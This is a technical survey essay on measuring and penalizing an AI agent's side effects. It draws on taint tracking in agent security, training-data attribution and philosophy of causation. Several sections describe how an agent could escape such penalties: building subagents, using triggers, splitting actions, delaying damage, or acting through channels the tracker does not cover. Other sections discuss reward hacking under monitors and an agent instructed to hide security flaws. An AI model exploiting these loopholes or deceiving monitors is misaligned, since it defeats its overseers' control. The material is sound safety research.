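The policy stopped every attack, but Costa and colleagues had marked as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that the benchmark's attackers use. Over-labelling made the basic agent complete fewer tasks under the policy. In Slack, it went from completing nearly all the tasks to a fifth of them.

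Designs from 2026 mostly refine how labels spread. ELBA, the system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), lets even the model that reads untrusted text use tools, but restricts them once it has read that text. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, ELBA and CaMeL both resisted all 105 attacks, even without a policy. *APPA* (2026) combines labels by keeping only the readers and the level of trust that all the sources allow, so a label can only become more restrictive during a run. It therefore provides controlled ways to settle the label of a source whose status was unclear. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adapts noninterference to language models, whose outputs are partly random, by comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes.

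None of this guarantees that a label reflects real influence. Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 cases, half of which contain a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool call. FIDES raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 flows, while their own auditing tool, NeuroTaint, raised 16 and missed 13. The comparison is somewhat biased towards NeuroTaint, since its designers wrote the benchmark and FIDES is meant to block actions, not to explain them afterwards. FIDES raises false alarms because it treats the existence of a path from a source to a tool call as strong evidence that information passed along it.

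A source can influence an agent's decision without any of its text being copied. To detect this, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral content and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. This is again a counterfactual test, but the model predicts the outcome instead of the agent being rerun. NeuroTaint found 37 of 40 such flows.

### Turning the labels outward

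These systems track untrusted data into the agent and stop at its tool calls. An impact penalty has to track the agent's influence from those calls onward. The first change, which is easy, is to give the agent's $k$-th tool call its own label, $\{a_k\}$. The FIDES rule above then passes the label to whatever the tool writes, including the shop's configuration file. But the build job isn't one of the agent's tools, so nothing would carry the label further.

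The labels also have to outlast the agent's session. NeuroTaint saves labels with the entries in an agent's long-term memory and restores them when the agent retrieves those entries days later. An impact penalty would need something similar for every shared file, database row and message, and the programs that use this data would have to pass the labels on. The penalty also can't rely on a fixed list of sinks, because it must count changes that nobody anticipated.

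Few agent systems keep such records. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to reverse what an agent had done, and argues that a system can't reverse an action unless it records the consequences. The file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects part of that record by holding an agent's file changes in a staging area until a user accepts them. In 11 test tasks, a routine command had hidden destructive effects, and no agent without the file system reliably prevented them. A penalty could use the staged changes to measure what a command did to files, including effects the agent didn't expect. The staged changes wouldn't show what other programs do with those files later.

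Labelling errors also have different consequences in a penalty than in a security system, where an unnecessary label blocks a harmless action and a missing one may let an attack through. In a penalty, an unnecessary label penalizes the agent for other people's work, and a missing one gives it a way to avoid the penalty. If the tracker doesn't cover network connections, training will favour policies that act through them. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent's application may be hostile and put their tracker outside it, which is sensible for a penalty too.

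### When a language model reads labelled text

Suppose an employee's AI assistant reads the shop's configuration once. Under the conservative rule, everything the assistant writes later in that conversation gets the agent's label, even text unrelated to the configuration, such as a soup recipe.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, measured how often this rule is wrong. They collected places where open-source programs call a language model and checked which inputs the output used, either by reflecting their content or by basing a decision on it. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect. This error rate is low for one call, but labels pass through many calls. If 13% of labels are wrong at each call and the errors are independent, a label that has passed through five calls reflects real use at every step only about half the time.

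Their method, Sightline, uses the model's attention patterns to trace information flows. In a transformer, only attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Xu and colleagues prove that, for small changes, an input can affect the output only through attention to that input. But a model also attends to many inputs that don't affect its output. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that an input was used, and sets its threshold so that it misses about 1% of real flows on average.

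At that setting, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The best competing method for each model removed 22% to 38%. Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. In a test with an agent under attack, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%.

The most interesting result for a production measure is that Sightline still identifies used text when the prompt contains other copies of it. A common alternative removes one input and checks whether the output becomes less likely. Xu and colleagues scored both methods by how well they separated a used input from an irrelevant one, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When they added two more copies of the used text to the prompt, the removal test fell from between 93 and 97 to between 54 and 69, while Sightline scored at least 99. The removal test did worse because the remaining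 copies were enough to produce the same output, just as Billy's stone would have been enough to break the bottle.

Sensitivity-based methods have a different weakness. *GIF* (2026) measures how much information small changes in the input carry to the output. This amount shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of its answer, even if the input is the only reason for that answer. On the most confident outputs, GIF scored between 63 and 75, and Sightline between 91 and 96.

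Following the actual process thus worked better than comparing outcomes in the cases where production and dependence differ. But attention alone isn't enough to identify which inputs matter. Sightline learned to identify them from labels that other language models assigned by judging whether the output reflected each input.

Costa and colleagues describe another remedy, which changes what the model reads. Their method finds the messages that influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those messages alone, so the others can't have affected the new answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests soft labels, which record how much information an output contains about each source. These would suit a penalty better than yes-or-no labels, but the paper treats precise tracking through language models as an open problem.

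A designer can also arrange the agents so that fewer of them see labelled data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of agents that shared tasks of 20 tool calls, without using real language models. An agent that received sensitive data kept the label for the rest of the task. With four sensitive calls per task, the share of calls that were labelled was about 5 percentage points higher when all messages passed through a coordinator than when agents communicated directly. Labels spread less in densely connected teams because fewer agents had to forward messages meant for others. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread, but no arrangement reliably stopped it.

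### Text that becomes training data

If someone trains a model on text that the agent wrote, labels stop being useful. Training mixes all the documents into the same weights, so a single labelled page would cause the model and everything it writes to be labelled. Training-data attribution instead assigns a number to how much the page affected a particular output.

The direct way to obtain that number is to train the model again without the page. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights after normal training on $n$ examples, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the weights after training without example $z$, and $\mathcal{L}(z', \theta)$ the loss, or prediction error, on a test example $z'$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

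$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}(z', \hat\theta_{-z}) - \mathcal{L}(z', \hat\theta).$$

Retraining a large model for every page is far too expensive. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result instead. They add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to the example $z$ in the average training loss. At the minimum of the loss its gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition gives the rate at which the weights change:

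$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z', \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta).$$

An influence function therefore estimates a leave-one-out counterfactual. The estimate can be close for a simple model. Suppose the model is the average of ten numbers, nine of them 0 and one of them 10, so $\hat\theta = 1$. With half the squared error as the loss, the formula predicts that removing the 10 would change the average by $(1 - 10)/10 = -0.9$, to 0.1. The actual average would be 0. In large neural networks, training usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, and the estimate can then be far from the result of retraining.

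Some methods retrain the model many times on random parts of the data and fit a simple formula to the results, but they still compare outcomes with and without an example. Leave-one-out comparisons fail when data is duplicated. If the agent posts the same false claim on 100 pages, removing any one page changes almost nothing, so each page seems harmless. To measure the agent's influence, a designer would have to remove all its pages together.

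A method called TracIn, from 2020, is closer to production because it follows the training run that actually took place. At every step $t$ that used $z$, it estimates how much the step reduced the loss on $z'$, and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z', \theta_t) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the step. Each of the 100 pages gets credit for what it did when its turn came. If every step is small and uses only one example, the credits of all the examples add up to roughly the total reduction in loss. The split depends on the order of training, however. The first copies usually get most of the credit, because the later ones have less left to teach.

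### Counting the effects of one line

The table applies the methods to the shop. It assumes that the taint trackers can follow labels through files and across the restart, which most can't do without extra rules.

| Method | Data labelled inside the system | Emails labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The agent application's own trace | The edit itself | 0 |
| FIDES rule, turned outward | The configuration file | 0 |
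| Taint tracking, explicit flows only | The line, its copy in the package, the number in the service's memory | 0 |
| Taint tracking with implicit flows | The same, and whatever the service records about each reminder | 400 |
| Agent-Warden's process and file labels | The configuration file, all 60 files of the package, every file the service then writes | 0 |
| The same, extended to the network | The same | 1,000 |
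| Rerun without the edit | None | 250 |

Only taint tracking with implicit flows finds exactly the emails that the agent's line determined. Process labels add much less overhead, but once they cover the network they also include the 600 order confirmations, because they can't separate what the service does with the line from everything else it does.

The rerun gives 250 rather than 400 because 150 of the reminders would have gone out under the old limit too. A production theorist would count all 400, since the service checked each of those customers against the agent's limit before sending the email. A designer could reasonably prefer 250, because the agent's edit made no difference to the other 150 customers.

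The preference for 250 becomes stronger if the agent changes nothing. Suppose it opens the file, replaces 30 with 30 and saves the file. The line now has the agent's label, and so do the 150 reminders that go out that night, although the shop behaves as before. The tracker can avoid this error by comparing each new value with the one it replaces and adding a label only if they differ. This comparison relies on a small baseline, as the mark theory does, but it doesn't require predicting what the shop would otherwise have done.

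## Turning measurements into a penalty

A log of exchanges or labelled changes contains many small numbers, but the penalty subtracted from the reward during training must be a single number. The designer has to decide how to combine the numbers, how heavily to weight the penalty relative to the task reward, and which effects to leave out because the task requires them.

### Total, peak or count

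Let $c_t$ be the impact at step $t$, for example the joules that cross the agent's boundary or the number of labelled objects that break. The designer can use the total over an episode, the peak, or the number of steps at which the impact exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\sum_t c_t, \qquad \max_t c_t, \qquad \sum_t \mathbf{1}[c_t > \theta].$$

A total suits effects that accumulate, such as heat or waste, but it gives one blow of 1,000 J the same value as a thousand nudges of 1 J. A peak distinguishes the two, but as a penalty it adds nothing for later pushes that are no stronger than the first violent one, so it works better as a limit on each step. A count suits harm that either happens or doesn't, although it gives a broken vase and a collapsed house the same weight. Zhang and colleagues combined a total with a peak by giving their maze robot an energy budget and a flow limit.

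A limit can apply on average or in every episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes both kinds. A limit of 10 J on the average total lets an agent transfer nothing in 99 episodes and 1,000 J in the hundredth, whereas a 10 J limit that must hold with probability 1 rules this out. When the measurement is a count of unsafe events, limiting the average also limits the chance of any occurring, because the probability of at least one event is never greater than the expected number. For example, keeping the expected number of broken vases per episode below 0.01 also keeps the chance of breaking any in an episode below 1%.

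### A weight or a budget

With a weighted penalty, the agent can always trade more impact for more reward. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, therefore put an upper bound on the task reward but none on the penalty, so that no gain is large enough to justify unlimited impact. The alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes its reward $r_t$ using only policies $\pi$ that keep within a budget $\xi$:

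$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \xi.$$

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. A budget has the units of the quantity it limits, so the designer can state it in joules without converting joules into reward. A weight sets how much reward offsets each unit of the penalized quantity, and finding a suitable one takes trial and error. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding the right weight took seven full training runs. Sometimes no weight works, as in a problem they give whose best solution meets the limit exactly. Every weight below 1 produces a solution that exceeds the limit, and every weight above 1 produces one that stays far below it and performs much worse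 on the task.

Budgets have drawbacks too. Below the limit, impact carries no penalty, so a robot with energy to spare has no reason to avoid the vase. The best action also depends on how much of the budget is left, which the robot can't tell from the room around it. Zanella and colleagues point out that this dependence violates the Markov property, the assumption behind most learning algorithms that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The designer can restore the property by adding the remaining budget to the state, or by ending the episode when the budget runs out.

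How the penalty takes effect at the budget limit also matters. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier method that tracks the remaining budget but subtracts nothing until the agent exceeds it, then subtracts the whole accumulated cost in one step. The agent's estimate of its future reward has to reproduce this jump. A designer can instead penalize only the excess over the budget, but according to *CSPO* (2026), such penalties often need large weights, which make training noisier and can make the agent overly cautious.

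Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, and most disturbance in a home is a matter of preference. A weighted penalty therefore seems reasonable for ordinary disturbance, with hard limits kept for the few cases where someone knows the acceptable level, such as the force of contact with a person.

### Predicted or recorded effects

A penalty on predicted effects applies as soon as the agent acts, and a control program can reject the action before anything breaks. But the prediction has to assume what the agent will do next. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the prediction assumes that the agent does nothing after opening the door, the agent is penalized for the vase whether or not it closes the door, so the penalty gives it no reason to close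 the door. Similarly, the prediction would assume that a robot that jumps does nothing to prepare for its landing.

A penalty for recorded effects applies only if the vase falls, so it gives the agent a reason to close the door. But training then has to connect a late penalty with an early action, and the agent can still delay damage until after the episode, as in the conveyor-belt example. A designer could subtract the predicted damage from the reward at once and add it back if the vase is still whole at the end of the episode, but this again requires a model that can predict the damage.

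### The agent's own model or an outside monitor

Armstrong and Levinstein have the agent calculate the penalty from its own model of the world, since it may foresee effects that no sensor will register. But they worry that an agent that can modify itself could change the penalty without changing its impact, by altering its model or how it processes the model's inputs. Ignorance could also make the penalty too low, because an agent that never checks what is behind a door can't predict that opening the door will break something there.

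An outside monitor avoids these problems but makes other errors. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a monitor's score to discourage an agent from cheating on its task. One version subtracts a fixed amount, usually equal to the full reward for a correct answer, whenever the score passes a threshold. The experimenters set this threshold at a false-positive rate of 5%, so an agent that always answered correctly and honestly would lose about 5% of its reward to false alarms. Another version subtracts an amount proportional to the score. A third leaves the reward unchanged but excludes flagged attempts from the policy update.

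It is probably safest to let an outside record determine the impact penalty and to use the agent's own model to predict it. The agent then loses reward when its predictions are wrong, so training improves them.

### Weights for the vase and the box

Suppose the robot arm is on a mobile base, and an object stands in its way. Pushing the object aside earns 10, and walking round it earns 8 and transfers no energy to it. The agent stops pushing when the penalty exceeds the 2 points it gains, so the weight at which it changes its mind is

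$$\beta^* = \frac{\text{extra reward}}{\text{extra impact}}.$$

For the harmless push of the box, which takes 235 J, this threshold is $2/235 = 0.0085$ per joule. For the nudge that breaks the vase, which takes 2.35 J, it is $2/2.35 = 0.85$ per joule. No weight therefore makes the agent push the box and avoid the vase. Below both thresholds, the agent pushes both objects. Between the thresholds, it walks round the box but still breaks the vase, and above both, it pushes neither.

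A budget doesn't help, because a budget large enough for one push of the box also allows a hundred nudges like the one that breaks the vase. Lindner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their chemical plant, where putting a high weight on the mass of waste leads to a shutdown and a low weight risks toxic waste.

The table shows the weights at which the agent stops pushing, for the different ways of counting joules.

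| What the penalty counts | Agent spares the vase above | Agent gives up the box above |
|---|---|---|
| Energy across the agent's boundary | 0.85 | 0.0085 |
| The same, plus stored energy released | 0.11 | 0.0085 |
| The same, minus heat from sliding | 0.13 | Never |

Only the last row contains weights that lead to the right choice in both rooms. But if the task is to lift the box onto a shelf, again for 2 points more than the alternative, the agent gives up the task at a weight of 0.013, far below the weight at which it spares the vase. A designer should therefore first check whether harmful actions have a higher penalty, relative to the reward they bring, than harmless ones. If they don't, no weight will prevent the harmful actions while still allowing the harmless ones.

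Overman and Bayati (2026) prove a general version of this calculation in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. If no action earns more than $B$ above a safe default, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least $\kappa$ before weighting, then a weight of $B/\kappa$ prevents all the harm. The required weight depends on the harmful action with the smallest penalty. If pressing the kettle's switch, which takes 0.006 J, could do harm and earn the same gain of 2, the weight would have to be about 333 per joule. The penalty for pushing the box would then be about 78,000 points.

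They also adjust the weight automatically. After every action, someone reports a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes by

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable average loss and $\eta$ the step size. Suppose the robot starts with no penalty and meets one vase after another, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. Each breakage raises the weight by 0.095, so it breaks nine vases before it first walks round one, and about one in twenty after that. It would have given up pushing boxes after the first breakage.

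In a test on 300 programming tasks, an AI agent wrote three solutions for each task, and about half the time it was told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models scored the solutions, and the penalty measured how much each solution's scores differed from those of the most minimal one. With a target of 5%, the method chose a flawed solution in 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55.0% without a penalty. To meet that target, it gave up most of the benefit of the better solutions. It solved only 14.3% of the tasks, down from 29.0% without a penalty and close to the 12.0% solved by the minimal solutions alone. Overman and Bayati add that a method that controls a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

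Tuning the weight by hand can also fail suddenly. The obvious procedure is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing, and the next one might make the agent dangerous. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a mild example of an abrupt change. When a penalty for entering lava was added to the task reward, even the smallest weight above zero, 0.01, brought visits to the lava close to their minimum. At the opposite extreme, *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on a penalty with no task reward. The agents avoided the penalty by doing nothing useful, and none of the training runs produced any success.

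### When every action affects everything

A penalty can't guide the agent if it is the same for every action. Suppose the penalty is $\beta$ times the number of variables the agent affects, however slightly. Even when it stands still, a robot warms the air, reflects light and attracts other objects by gravity, and these effects spread to everything that a signal at the speed of light can reach. If $N$ variables are within reach, every action $a$ has the penalty $\beta N$, so $r(a) - \beta N$ ranks the actions exactly as the reward $r(a)$ does alone.

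Training may not reveal this saturation. An agent with a simple model of its surroundings connects each action with only a few effects, so the penalty still favours careful actions. If a more capable version finds that every action is connected to everything else, the penalty stops favouring careful actions just as the agent becomes more powerful.

Penalties with a baseline fail differently in chaotic environments. Doing nothing incurs no penalty, but any other action soon leads to a very different state. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect the agent to do nothing under most penalty weights, and to cause side effects when the weight is low enough for it to act.

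Another problem with labels is that once the label has spread to every object in the room, the penalty also counts changes made by other people. This gives the agent the same reason to prevent those changes as a starting-state baseline does.

Labels spread this far in practice. Researchers who trace stolen bitcoin have used a "poison" rule, which counts everything that leaves a wallet containing stolen coins as stolen, and a "haircut" rule, which counts each payment as stolen in proportion to the wallet's share of stolen coins. The blog Light Blue Touchpaper reports that, after thousands of blocks of transactions, the poison rule blacklists millions of addresses, while the haircut rule dilutes the label until it is of little use. According to *Making Bitcoin Legal*, the haircut rule marked 2,694,051 addresses after a theft of 46,653 bitcoin in 2012, and fewer than 24% of all accounts had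 no such mark.

A rule from an 1816 English court case works much better. It treats the first money into an account as the first money out, and it marked only 371,544 addresses for the same theft. A similar convention could determine which joules in a shared cart came from the robot. It would not help with files, because copying a file doesn't use it up.

### Thresholds, decay and coarser variables

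The simplest remedy for saturation is to ignore exchanges below a certain size. A threshold of 0.01 J per contact removes most irrelevant ones, such as a draught from the moving arm, but it also removes the press of the kettle's switch.

Decay weakens the label with time or with each object it passes through. If its strength halves at every link, the fifth object counts for 1/32 of its change. Security systems use decay to keep labels from reaching everything. *Marlin* (2024) deletes labels after a set time or number of steps, and restarts both limits when it finds a further match with a known attack. Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, in *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, weaken labels based on how harmless programs usually behave, and treat suspicious programs more strictly. This reduced false alarms more than tenfold. The survey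 *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) nevertheless concludes that such methods only mitigate the problem and may create vulnerabilities.

If the label decays along the causal chain, the penalty misses effects that are slow or indirect. An agent could choose a longer conveyor belt, so that the label has faded by the time the vase falls. Energy fades along many chains as friction turns it into heat, but harm often doesn't. An order to delete a database does as much damage after being forwarded ten times as after being forwarded once.

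The third remedy is to describe the world more coarsely. Armstrong and Levinstein propose millions or even billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V$ is the list of their values, $X$ the event that someone switches the agent on, and $\neg X$ the event that nobody does, one version of their penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such list:

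$$\max_v \big| P(V = v \mid X) - P(V = v \mid \neg X) \big|.$$

Comparing probabilities avoids penalizing effects that nobody could predict. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter who then decides a close election. This shouldn't count as a large impact, because many other small events could also have decided the election. The formula compares the world with and without the agent, but a production measure could use the same idea by recording only changes in coarse variables, such as which room an object is in and whether it is intact.

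A penalty on coarse variables misses any harm that leaves those variables unchanged. If the variables include the positions of the furniture but not its condition, the agent can scratch every table without penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the large number of variables to prevent an agent from gaining great power unnoticed, which is a different aim from protecting a vase. Lindner and colleagues add that chaotic effects, such as those in the weather, can still change coarse variables, and that an advanced agent might replace the coarse description with a finer one.

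### Effects that the task requires

A robot that makes tea has to heat water, so the designer has to exempt that effect from the penalty. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) does this by penalizing changes in every variable except the ones the current skill is meant to change. It gives those variables a weight of zero and divides the weight of each other variable by its range, so that variables with large values don't dominate the penalty. This works well when someone has divided the state into variables and knows which ones the skill should change, but exempting the water's temperature also exempts boiling the kettle dry.

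Tasks also have consequences that nobody lists. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to find everything that follows from reaching the goal, and preventing the agent from undoing those effects. If a designer also used the diagram to choose exemptions, the penalty would exempt everything that follows from boiling the water, including the cup of tea but also the steam that ruins the wallpaper. Armstrong and Levinstein accept a similar risk when they exempt the content of an agent's message. The penalty then restricts the other ways the agent could affect the world, but it doesn't make the message safe.

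An allowance based on measured energy use can still permit damage, although it looks more objective. A designer could penalize only the energy above the most that a trained policy used in trial runs, which is the amount Zanella and colleagues put in their energy tank. If the trained policy usually breaks a vase on the way, the allowance includes the energy for breaking it.

No measurement can decide which effects belong to the task and which are side effects. Pressing the kettle's switch heats the water for the tea and also produces the steam that ruins the wallpaper, both through an unbroken causal chain. The two effects differ because someone asked for the tea. Production is transitive, so nothing in the chain marks the point where the task ends and the side effects begin. The designer has to supply that point from knowledge of the task's purpose, although an impact penalty was supposed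 to reduce the need for such knowledge.

### How an agent can lower the penalty

A penalty per joule favours triggers if it leaves out the energy they release. If a robot can clear its path by pushing the box itself or by pressing a button that starts a powered conveyor, pressing the button incurs a smaller penalty at every weight above zero, so training will tend to replace pushes with switches, however much energy the switches release. Counting the released energy removes this advantage, but only for triggers that the log covers.

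Thresholds encourage the agent to split its actions. With a threshold of 1 J per push, the robot can move the box 3 m without any penalty by pushing it 236 times, less than 1.3 cm at a time. Adding up the transfers to each object over a period prevents this, unless the agent waits for the next period. If the penalty above the threshold is fixed, an agent that has passed the threshold can do more damage without any further penalty. A penalty that rises gradually with the measured amount avoids both problems, but it applies to the many small effects that the threshold was meant to exclude.

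The agent can also act through another system. Stuart Armstrong analyses this for penalties that use a baseline in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In his example, an agent in a small grid earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how much the agent's own ability to reach a red button differs from the baseline. The agent can build a second robot, the subagent, from nearby parts.

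With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then to act freely. Switching the subagent on doesn't change how quickly the agent could reach the red button, so there is no penalty. The agent then does nothing, which by definition has no penalty, while the subagent acts. With the ordinary inaction baseline, the subagent can take a shortcut past the red button that would have brought a penalty if the agent had taken it. Pressing the button would still bring a penalty. The agent also has to give up some control, since a subagent that obeyed every order would add to the agent's abilities and so bring a penalty.

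Armstrong objects to including the subagent's abilities in the penalty because this requires a definition of a subagent. The agent could achieve the same result with a rolling boulder, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it decided to turn south.

Tracing avoids this objection. The label passes to whatever the agent assembles or pushes, so the designer doesn't have to distinguish a robot from a boulder. The label also remains while the agent does nothing. If the subagent breaks a vase, the agent is penalized for it, at least under a rule that passes the label on in full.

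But the remedies for saturation partly reopen the loophole. A subagent can outlast a label that expires after one turn by waiting two, and a later expiry only means that it has to wait longer. If the penalty counts only the energy that crosses the agent's boundary, a subagent with its own battery adds nothing to the penalty once it has been assembled. And if every new agent gets its own budget, building more agents increases the total permitted damage. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the related risk that many agents with low individual impact could have a large impact together.

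Tracing also penalizes only what the subagent has done. Armstrong's baseline penalties are meant to limit what the agent could do, but they fail because they measure only the agent's own abilities. A production measure leaves out abilities, so an agent could build a very powerful machine and be penalized only for the parts it moved, until someone or something switched the machine on.

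## Testing the penalty on cases it may misjudge

Philosophers test theories of causation on small invented cases in which a cause has no physical connection to its effect, or in which two events are physically connected but neither causes the other. A designer can use the same cases to find a penalty's errors before training an agent on it. The six cases below involve a household robot, and each has a counterpart for a software agent.

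| Case | In the house | In software | Should the penalty count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | The robot pushes a vase off a shelf. A second robot would have done so a moment later. | The agent overwrites a record with wrong data. A scheduled script would have done the same. | Yes |
| Assigned plant | The robot doesn't water a plant that its owner told it to water, and the plant dies. | The agent doesn't renew its owner's security certificate as instructed, and the website goes down. | Yes |
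| Neighbour's plant | The same, but nobody asked the robot to water the plant. | The same, but the website belongs to a stranger. | No |
| Removed guard | The robot takes the rail off a shelf. A visitor later bumps the shelf, and a vase rolls off. | The agent deletes the line that makes a program reject oversized orders. A customer later places one by mistake. | Yes |
| Trigger | The robot slides back a latch, and a spring slams a hatch onto a vase. | The agent sets a flag that starts a job, and the job deletes records. | Yes |
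| Chalk | The robot puts a chalk mark on the white billiard ball. A player then sinks the black ball with it. | The agent adds a comment to a script. The script then deletes old records, as it always does. | No |

The verdict on the backup depends on the assumption that the designer wants the robot to be careful even when holding back would not save the vase. The chalk case raises the question of whether the robot should lose reward when a ball disappears from the table, which the penalty counts as a change.

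### Five measures on six cases

The energy measure tracks the energy, in joules, that crosses the robot's boundary. Information flow is the mutual information between the robot's choice and the loss, with acting and not acting weighted equally. Object labels spread from one object to another at every contact. Software labels track individual bytes, including through a program's branches, and their column refers to the software versions of the cases. The plain counterfactual comparison replays the episode with the robot doing nothing in place of the action, lets everyone else react, and counts the losses that disappear.

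The entries follow from these definitions. They assume perfect sensors and a perfect simulator, so every error comes from the measure itself.

| Case | Energy | Information flow | Object labels | Software labels | Replay without the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Right: the push does work on the vase | Wrong: the vase breaks either way | Right: the robot touches the vase | Right: the agent wrote the wrong data | Wrong: the vase breaks either way |
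| Assigned plant | Wrong: no transfer | Right: watering would save it | Wrong: no contact | Wrong: the agent writes nothing | Wrong: the robot did nothing anyway |
| Neighbour's plant | Right: no transfer | Wrong: watering would save it | Right: no contact | Right: the agent writes nothing | Right: the robot did nothing anyway |
| Removed guard | Wrong: none of the robot's energy reaches the vase | Right: the rail decides the outcome | Wrong: the rail doesn't touch the vase | Wrong: a deleted line leaves nothing to label | Right: the rail would have held the vase |
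| Trigger | Wrong: the robot supplies almost none of the energy | Right: the latch decides the outcome | Right: the latch touches the spring | Right: the flag decides whether the job runs | Right: the hatch would have stayed open |
| Chalk | Right: the player supplies the energy | Right: the ball drops either way | Wrong: the label passes from white to black | Right: the script never uses the comment | Right: the ball drops either way |
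| Correct | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Six cases are too few to rank the measures, and the pattern of errors matters more than the totals. Information flow does worse than its total suggests, because it assigns the same 1 bit to a robot that waters the assigned plant every day and to one that lets the plant die.

The replay misses the assigned plant because the robot neglects it in the baseline too. Omissions are therefore a problem for inaction baselines as well as process measures.

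The designer can exchange one error for another by applying software labels to whole files and processes instead of bytes. The labels then catch the deleted line, because the order program reads the edited file, but they also label everything the commented script deletes.

### Absences and the gunshot

No physical process connects a failure to act to its result. The robot that neglects the plant exchanges no energy with it, touches nothing near it and sends no message about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that whatever someone did instead of watering the plant has no physical link to its death either. If the robot was vacuuming the hall, tracing the effects of the vacuuming would lead to a clean carpet, not to the dead plant.

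Schaffer (2000), in *Causation by Disconnection*, argues that absences matter well beyond cases of neglect, because many causes work with no physical connection to their effects. If he is right, a designer can't account for absences just by tracing actions and keeping a separate list of duties. A later version of the argument, which Illari quotes, uses the example of a gunshot through the heart. Pulling the trigger moves a catch, called the sear, out of the path of a compressed spring. The spring uncoils and the powder explodes, but the finger supplies none of the energy that drives the spring. The bullet also kills through an absence, because the damaged heart stops sending oxygenated blood to the brain and the brain cells starve.

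If Schaffer is right, a pure process measure fails even when someone is shot in the heart. An energy log would show the bullet's energy entering the heart, but no entry would connect it to the death. A robot that parks on a garden hose kills the plants at the far end in the same way, by cutting off their water.

By the same argument, the trigger and the removed guard are nearly the same case. The robot removed a latch that held back a spring in one, and a rail that held back a vase in the other. Object labels give the right result for the latch only because it touches the spring as it slides. If the robot instead turned off a magnet that held the hatch open, the hatch would move because a force had stopped, and an exchange-based trace would show nothing passing to the hatch at that moment.

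Schaffer (2012), in *Disconnection and Responsibility*, objects to dismissing such cases as not really causation, because anyone who rejects causation by absences must also deny that beheading causes death. Illari adds that scientists routinely treat absences as causes. In neuroscience, for example, calcium enters a cell once magnesium no longer blocks its path, and researchers count the missing magnesium as a cause.

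### Dowe's reply

Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, accepts that no process links an omission to its result, and concludes that omissions and preventions are not causes. They belong to a related category that Dowe calls quasi-causation, which is essentially the possibility of genuine causation. The definition of prevention says that $A$ prevented $B$ if $A$ occurred, $B$ did not, and there was some $x$ such that

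1. $A$ interacted causally with the process due to $x$, and
2. if $A$ had not occurred, $x$ would have caused $B$.

The definition of omission is built on it. The absence of $A$ quasi-caused $B$ if $B$ occurred, $A$ did not, and there was some $x$ such that

1. $x$ caused $B$, and
2. if $A$ had occurred, it would have prevented $B$ by interacting with $x$.

For the assigned plant, $A$ is watering, $B$ is the plant's death, and $x$ is the drying of the soil. A log can show that the soil dried out and the plant died, but the program has to simulate a week in which the robot waters the plant to show that watering would have interrupted this. Prevention also requires simulation, because a log of contacts can settle condition 1 but not condition 2. For the removed guard, which is a prevention of a prevention, the program must simulate the visitor's bump with the rail in place and check that the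 rail stops the vase.

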